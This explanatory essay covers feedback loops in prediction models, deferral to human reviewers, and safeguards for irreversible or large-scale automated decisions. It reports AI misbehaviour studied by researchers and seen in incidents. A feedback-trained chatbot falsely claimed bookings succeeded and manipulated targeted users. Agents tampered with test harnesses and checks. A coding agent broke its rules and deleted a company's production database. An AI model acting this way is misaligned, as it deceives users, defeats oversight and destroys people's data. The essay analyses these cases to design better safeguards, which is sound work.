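Doctors use predictions to choose treatments, and the treatments change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy at the end of life because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

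A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Before the change, everyone received radiotherapy, and 70% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months. In this example, radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 20% of the fast group survive six months. Under the new rule, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

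A common measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the same ranking score used to compare the pneumonia models. If the two groups are the same size and ties count as half, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the untreated patients now die more often, as the model predicted. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the new rule was working.

A change in the score can mean different things depending on whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

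| Earlier practice | New rule | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

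Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones. It would detect the change at the cancer centre, where the model predicts that 40% of the fast group will survive and only 20% do. But it would also flag a model that had doubled survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where doing so made no difference. In the paper's 2023 preprint, they criticised the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance.

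Retraining can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO from such patients, they die, and the model, retrained on those deaths, predicts 0% for the next ones. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

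A correct warning can also make a model look inaccurate when doctors act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. The model then seems to exaggerate the risk, and the hospital may abandon it. If the hospital instead retrains it on these patients, the new version may rate similar patients as safe. This is the same error as in the asthma case, except that the model's own warnings caused the misleading data.

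*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a self-fulfilling prediction may leave the outcome unchanged and affect only how it comes about. When doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same in the records as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so nobody can learn how often the doctors were right.

The best test of a medical model is a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or hospitals use the model and others don't, and researchers compare how the patients do. This measures the harm or benefit directly, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is to predict what would happen to each patient under each treatment, which needs data from trials or strong assumptions about how doctors chose treatments in the past.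 *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also identifies patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction as a useful source of evidence.

### Higher scores from changing the people or the measure

The shop and the hospital accidentally changed the outcomes they were predicting. A system that optimises a score can also learn to change outcomes because doing so raises its score. In one of Perdomo's examples, a coin's bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. Retraining settles on a model that matches the coin's bias, but a model that exaggerates the bias has a lower average error, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

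Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, discuss a news recommender that is judged on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with varied tastes. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a change may be welcome, as when a collision warning changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

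Krueger and colleagues tested which learning methods exploit this opportunity. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both if the program doesn't try to influence them. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. Programs trained the ordinary way did not use this trick. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same goal but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often produced learners that used the trick, because population-based training selects for results over a longer period.

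In a simulated news service, the same addition made users' interests drift earlier and faster. The researchers tried regularly moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

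Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait attracts clicks at once and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and all of them have flaws. If only Bob's initial preferences count and he already believes in conspiracies, the system will keep him believing even if he starts to doubt. A stricter rule allows only policies that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as inaction, and in this example only inaction qualifies.

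Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the idea on the kind of language model behind chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

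Reducing the share of simulated users who rewarded this encouragement to only 2% made little difference. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language stayed the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. No real people took part, so the experiments show that this kind of training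 can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

Some evidence comes from products. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. Many researchers have blamed such flattery, or sycophancy, on training that rewards the answers people prefer. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy seems to arise mainly before this training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that the preferred answers were only slightly more validating on average. The largest differences were often in cases where it was right to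 agree with the user.

These findings weaken the claim that ordinary human ratings teach flattery, but they don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who showed what happens when some users reward harmful answers. Training on human feedback can also strengthen an existing bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), biased answers became more common during training even with three improved versions of the reward model, the program that scores answers in place of people. All three gave higher scores to the biased answers, which were also better in quality, so training that favored quality also favored the bias.

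A system may also change how its results are measured. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI agents switched off checks in test code, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results. The risk is greater with agents that improve their own harness, the software that runs and tests a model, because each version inherits the changes made to the last. One tampered check can therefore inflate the scores of every later version. Earlier benchmarks checked whether an agent cheats on a given task, so the paper instead audits agents' changes to the harness code from round to round. A simpler precaution is to keep the tests where the agent can't edit them.

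### What a reviewer of single decisions could see

A person who checks decisions one at a time could catch some of these faults. Someone who reads a code change can notice that it disables a test, and someone with access to the booking tool's log can see that the chatbot lied. A cancer specialist who knows that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy might object as soon as the first patient is refused it, even though the model's accuracy report looks excellent.

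Finding the right case to check is harder. If a model misleads only 2% of its users, a reviewer has to read 149 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in which a user was misled. Even then, subtler faults look harmless in any single case. Asking a traveller about the weather in New York is normal, and sending a patrol to an area with slightly more recorded crime is reasonable. The problem appears only when someone compares many cases, for example by checking whether users cancel their plans more often after the booking tool fails, or whether patrols have drifted away from the pattern of crime that surveys of victims suggest.

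The lender's own data doesn't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, however many cases a reviewer examines. The reviewer could read all thousand refusals to self-employed applicants and find that each one followed the rules. To discover that 920 of these people would have repaid, the lender needs to get data from elsewhere or lend to some of them.

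## Deciding when to act and when to ask a person

A reviewer can catch errors only in the decisions they see, and no one has time to review every decision a busy system makes. Many systems therefore act alone in most cases and hand the rest to a person, which engineers call deferral. The hard part is choosing which cases to hand over.

### A rule for a single decision

Suppose a company's software is about to pay an invoice. Let p be the probability that the payment is right, h the harm if it is wrong and c the cost of asking a reviewer. If the software acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)h. If it asks a perfect reviewer, who stops every wrong payment and no right ones, the cost is c, whatever p is. Asking is therefore cheaper when

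(1 − p)h > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/h.

If a wrong payment costs $100 and an accountant's check costs $1, the threshold for acting alone is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. Software that is 98% sure should still ask, because acting alone has an expected loss of $2, which is more than the cost of the check. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the software correctly estimates the probability that it is right.

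Reviewers miss some errors, so let r be the share that the accountant catches. Asking then costs c plus the expected harm from the errors that get through, or c + (1 − p)(1 − r)h. This is less than the expected cost of acting alone when (1 − p)rh > c. If the accountant catches only 14% of errors, the threshold for acting alone falls to 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93.

| Probability that the payment is right | Expected cost of acting alone | Asking a perfect reviewer | Asking one who catches 14% of errors |
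|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.43 |
| 95% | $5.00 | $1.00 | $5.30 |
| 90% | $10.00 | $1.00 | $9.60 |

At 95% confidence, the software should ask the perfect reviewer but not the weak one. Skipping the weak reviewer doesn't make the payment any safer, since one in 20 is still wrong and the company expects to lose $5 an invoice instead of $1. The threshold fell only because the check became nearly worthless, but a manager who sees the software asking less often could easily conclude that the software has become more reliable. The company would do better to improve the check. If the accountant caught half the errors, asking at 95% would reduce the expected cost to $3.50 an invoice.

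### Doing nothing, asking or acting

The rule is much older than today's AI agents. C.-K. Chow worked on it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns machines that sort patterns into classes and may leave a case unclassified, known as the reject option. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should classify a case only when its most probable class has a probability above 1 − c.

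With c = 0.2, for example, the cut-off is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine then doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, since it would classify the case either way. It only needs to determine whether the probability is above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces errors among the cases the machine handles, but leaves more cases for a person to decide.

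Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to an assistant called LookOut, built at Microsoft. LookOut read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. These numbers are invented:

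| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Weighting each column by its probability gives two thresholds. The system should do nothing below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.67, and act above 0.67. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on another task. If the window's value drops from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises to 0.75. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

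Two other features of LookOut limited the harm from its mistakes. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. When it asked a question and the user ignored it, it apologised and disappeared without acting.

An agent that is unsure what a user wants can sometimes act without asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested language models on tasks such as scheduling meetings. Suppose a user asks for a slot "early in the week", which could mean Monday only or any day before Wednesday. A free slot on Monday fits both readings, so the agent should book it. If each reading can be met but no single slot fits both, the agent should ask. If no slot satisfies the request, it should propose the smallest change that the user allows. The researchers found that agents can recognise uncertainty and still take the wrong next step,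 such as asking when they already have enough information to act.

An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty without asking a person, for example by running a test on its code. The test takes time and money, so the same kind of comparison applies. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that language-model agents failed to make such tradeoffs optimally even in simple settings, whether researchers prompted them or trained them with reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to estimate the uncertainty and give the agent that estimate before it chooses what to do.

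### Deferring to a particular person

Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, as if whoever receives the cases were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption. It gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The same applies if the doctor's decisions are more biased against a group of patients than the model's.

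This approach, learning to defer, replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the person would do. Let q be the probability that the person would decide this case correctly. The model should defer when (q − p)h > c. A model with 80% confidence should therefore keep a case that the doctor would get right 70% of the time, even if c is zero.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's past decisions. They illustrate the advantage with two groups of cases and a model too simple to handle both. Trained by itself, the model is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If an expert already handles the larger group perfectly, the model should be fitted only to the smaller one.

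Estimating q is harder when the person has information that the system lacks. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are people she has treated for years and half are strangers, and she is right 99% of the time about the patients she knows and 81% of the time about the strangers. A model that is right 90% of the time for both groups should defer the patients she knows and keep the strangers, which would make the pair right 94.5% of the time. But if the records don't show whom she knows, the deferral rule can use only her average of 90%, which gives it no basis for choosing. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. A deferral rule must locate the cases where each partner is better, which is impossible when the human relies on information that the system can't observe. Letting the doctor claim patients herself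 would help in a case like this.

People's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy cases, a harm the accountant example left out.

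Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that adjusts to the expert's recent record. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed rules that ignore changes over time at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. But the rule gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from cases it defers, just as a lender sees repayment records only for applicants it accepts. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered.

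### When a system misjudges its own accuracy

All these rules depend on p, which the system has to estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that it is right in 99% of the cases it rates at 99%. Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. If the invoice software overstates its accuracy by 5 percentage points, it acts alone when the true probability is only 94%, where the expected loss is $6 and a check would cost $1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

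Calibration is not enough, because software can be calibrated on average without distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. Suppose that of every 1,000 invoices, 950 are routine and the software always gets them right, while 50 are unusual and it gets 90% of them right. If it reports 99.5% confidence for every invoice, it is perfectly calibrated overall but never refers one to a person. Its five errors cost $500, whereas asking a person about the 50 unusual invoices would have cost $50.

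Language models have this problem in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight of them to predict decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. In most runs, the prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy. This let the researchers find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

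The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would probably escalate even if the hint were certain to be right. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%. Neither size nor design predicted how cautious a model would be, so a company that upgrades its model may unintentionally change how often the system asks a person.

Without the hint, the models were overconfident in 66% of the conditions tested. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one condition about toxic comments.

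DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. When an error is four times as costly as escalating, the right threshold for acting is 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model could reason at greater length. Qwen3.5-9B learned to apply the rule almost perfectly after training on worked examples of the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the hint that gave the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, because it still could not estimate p and made up a number.

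*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, which were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. An agent that relied on such confidence to decide when to ask a person would tend to act alone on the cases where it most needs help and ask about the ones it could handle.

The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents researched difficult questions on the web and stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal tested averaged above 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor guide to the result. The paper recommends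 letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. This suits research, since a wrong answer can be thrown away. An agent that sends payments or deletes files along the way would need a reliable signal earlier.

### Cases unlike anything in the training data

A system can be uncertain about a case because the case is ambiguous or because it is novel. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate grounds for rejection. A case is ambiguous when the system has seen many similar cases and they turned out both ways. It is novel when it comes from a region with little or no training data, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes it.

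A confidence threshold catches ambiguous cases much better than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a lender's model has learned that a higher income makes repayment more likely, and someone enters an applicant's income with two extra zeros. The training data included no income that high, but the model extends the trend and may give a probability of repayment close to 100%. The system then approves the loan because the probability is above the threshold, although a person should have reviewed the application.

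The lender also needs to check whether the input resembles the data the model learned from. The cooling controller BCOOLER had a similar check, because the predictions of its ten networks tended to differ in rare situations. But the networks can also agree and be wrong, and an input can look familiar even when the world has changed. For example, an invoice from a regular supplier looks the same after a criminal has replaced the bank details.

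### Electric Elves: office assistants that learned when to ask

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the best-documented early attempt to teach software when to ask a person, made at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The system had about 15 software agents and ran around the clock from June 1, 2000. Nine of the agents were personal assistants, each called Friday, which tracked their users' locations, rescheduled meetings when users were late, volunteered users for presentations and ordered lunch. Ten members of a research group used the system heavily until December.

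*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday failed. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (sets of branching if-then rules), one to choose the action and the other to choose whether to ask.

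Early tests went well, but when Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time in a meeting room because the missing person's assistant was still waiting for a reply. The developers then made Friday act by itself if the user had not replied within five minutes, but this led to new failures.

One Friday assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. The same assistant volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again because it had learned a bad rule from a few examples. It had asked him first, but the time ran out. Another assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. In the last two cases, Friday correctly recognised that it should ask, but it took the risky action when nobody answered, whereas LookOut would have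 withdrawn.

In the fourth failure, which was of a different kind, an assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times by five minutes each, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, and each delay was too minor to justify interrupting anyone. A rule applied to one decision at a time can't account for the accumulated delay. If a delay costs 50 cents in annoyance and a question costs $1, each delay is cheaper than asking, but 50 delays cost $25.

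The developers replaced the decision trees with explicit planning. They gave Friday estimates of how likely the user was to respond, how good its own decision would be and how disruptive it would be to keep colleagues waiting. Friday then compared sequences of actions and chose the one with the best expected result for the whole group. It could take a decision back if the user didn't reply, or postpone the meeting to give the user more time. In one plan, Friday asks the user five minutes before the meeting, keeps waiting at the start time, and delays the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hasn't arrived five minutes later. The planner also penalized repeated delays so heavily that it effectively ruled out a fourth.

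Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of different strategies for a small meeting when the user was in the office. Acting alone scored 14.8. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 because of the harm to everyone else. Asking first and taking the decision back after a while scored 41.9. These scores come from the researchers' own model of the harms involved, but they show why a system that always defers to its user can do worse than one that always acts alone.

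Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the meeting delays without being told to. After the change to planning, none of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the users included the people who built the system and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late.

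The planner could still be wrong about what people wanted, and it would have needed a long time to learn some things that users already knew about themselves. So the developers let users set constraints. Some users banned rescheduling meetings to lunchtime. Others banned Friday from acting alone in certain situations. For example, a user who always answered when in the office could require Friday to ask them what to do if they were still there at the time of a meeting. The planner chose the best plan among those that met every constraint, and ruled out earlier actions that might lead to a forbidden situation. Friday could not break a constraint to get a better score, whatever it later learned about its user's habits.

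## Irreversible, fast and large-scale decisions, and the limits placed on them

In the office where Friday worked, the worst result of an error was usually an annoyed colleague. Errors are more serious when nobody can undo them, when they repeat across many people, or when they cause damage faster than anyone can react. Engineers use a delay or undo period for irreversible actions, a cap or gradual release for decisions made at scale, and an automatic stop for fast decisions.

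### What waiting is worth

An action with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100 is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so a system that only checks whether the expected result is positive will act immediately. But if waiting reduces the result by 1 and reveals whether the action would succeed, the system can skip the action when it would fail, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average.

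If someone can undo the error, limiting the total loss to 5, acting now is worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, while waiting is still worth 8.5. A system with the same 95% confidence should therefore wait in the first case and act in the second.

The system should act at once only when the expected loss from an error is smaller than the loss from waiting. This is the previous section's rule for asking a reviewer, with the loss from waiting in place of the loss from the check. If waiting loses 1 unit, the system needs 99% confidence to act at once when an error would lose 100 units, but only 80% when an error would lose 5. In the first case, raising its confidence from 95% to 98% would not change the decision, but an undo button that reduced the loss from 100 to 5 would.

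The argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the gain from learning while one waits. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the net gain from postponing. In the first case above, waiting and learning is worth 8.5, while waiting and then acting without having learned would be worth 3.5, so the learning is worth 5. Acting immediately is worth 4.5, so the net gain from postponing is 8.5 − 4.5 = 4.

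When the error can be undone for 5, the learning is still worth 0.25, but postponing loses 0.75 overall. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found that a critic of the original argument had confused these two quantities. They also stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but that value is sometimes still high enough to justify acting.

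Waiting helps only if the information arrives during the wait. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If only acting brings the information, the case for some action is stronger. The lender in the earlier sections has this problem, since it learns nothing more about the applicants it refuses, however long it waits. How much it should risk depends on how much a small trial reveals. For environmental damage, Fisher and Hanemann think separate research can usually provide the information, so there is no need to build the project first.

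### A deletion that took nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it sent the cloud provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the storage volume holding both the live data and the backups.

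The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the data.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it as any deployment script would. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to commands from programs too. In the terms of the example above, this reduces the loss caused by an error from 100 to 5 without making the agent any more reliable.

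PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent broke them. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that real safeguards belong in the infrastructure. A token that worked only in the test environment would have made the command fail, whatever the agent had concluded. Much of the press coverage dwelt on the agent's written "confession" listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, when asked. Railway's account of the token and the missing delay is much more useful.

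An undo period protects people only if someone notices the error in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers couldn't work, but a wrong figure in an old record could easily go unnoticed for 48 hours. Some actions, such as sending confidential files to a stranger, can't be reversed, so the delay has to come before them.

### A thousand officials and one policy

Suppose 1,000 officials each decide one case, and each has a 5% chance of making an error. If their errors are independent, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7, so more than 75 errors would be very rare. Now suppose one piece of software decides all 1,000 cases and has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 50, but there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of 1,000.

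Most real systems fall between these extremes. If n decisions each have an error probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation in the example is 6.9. With ρ = 0.1 it is 69, and with ρ = 1 it is 218. So even a weak tendency to fail together makes the bad years much worse. Officials' errors are not fully independent either, since officials may share the same training or prejudices.

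The number of errors matters most where an institution can handle only a few. An appeals office with staff for 100 cases a month can deal with 50 wrong refusals, but not with 1,000. However, a single software fault can be easier to find and can be fixed with one correction, while 50 officials may each have erred for a different reason. The correction helps future applicants more than the 1,000 already wrongly refused.

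A confidence threshold for single decisions gives the same result for the officials and the software, because each decision has a 5% chance of error in both cases, so the limit has to apply to the total number of decisions. One way to do this is staged scope, in which the software decides 10 cases, then 100, then all 1,000. A fault that affects every case shows up in the first ten, but one that affects one case in 100 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in them. Staged scope also requires the results of each stage to be known before the next begins. A lender that expanded every week would reach its full volume months before the first borrowers had time to default.

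A rate or spending cap works even when nobody knows what might go wrong. A spending cap of $1,000 a day limits an agent's daily losses to that amount, provided that the cap covers every account the agent can use. The cap also has to apply to the total of small actions, because Friday's 50 five-minute delays would each have passed any reasonable limit on a single delay.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

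On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software followed programmed instructions and did not learn from its results, so the case shows that a fast automated system can cause large losses even without machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

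Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that turned on Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When orders meant for the new code arrived on August 1, that server started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.

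The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a short position of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own.

Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the stock exchange programme Knight had written it for did not start until August 1, so the earlier stages never tested it on a real order of the new kind. Although fewer servers had the new code at first, this did not limit how many orders could go wrong.

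The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed it in under a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Knight's monitoring screen sent no alerts and did not show the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them from memory. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

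Knight had warnings before the losses. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk produced quotes from leftover test data. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the August losses.

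### Limits that reject an order before it reaches the market

Knight had broken the market access rule, which was already in force. The rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. Brokers must run these controls themselves and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

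The rule covers single orders, short periods and totals because a check on one can miss problems that a check on another would catch. A size limit on single orders would have done little at Knight, where millions of small orders caused the trouble. Counting orders over a short period, or comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

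Some brokers still get these limits wrong. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set thresholds that did not suit their type of business, exempted some kinds of orders, or relied on several separate controls without considering them together. Some lacked adequate procedures for raising a limit temporarily and restoring it afterwards. The same could happen in any organisation if someone raises a limit on a busy day and nobody remembers to lower it.

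FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. It recommends that employees record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. Hard blocks suit orders that nobody should ever send, while soft blocks suit unusual orders that may be legitimate.

### A separate checker and something to fall back on

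Fixed bounds and caps stop actions that are too large, but not actions that are normal in size and wrong in the circumstances, such as an ordinary pump setting on a day when another pump has failed. A separate checker can stop these if it examines each proposed action together with the current state of the equipment and can veto it. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that discusses placing non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. The checker can be much simpler than the policy it supervises, because recognising a dangerous temperature is easier than finding the cheapest safe one.

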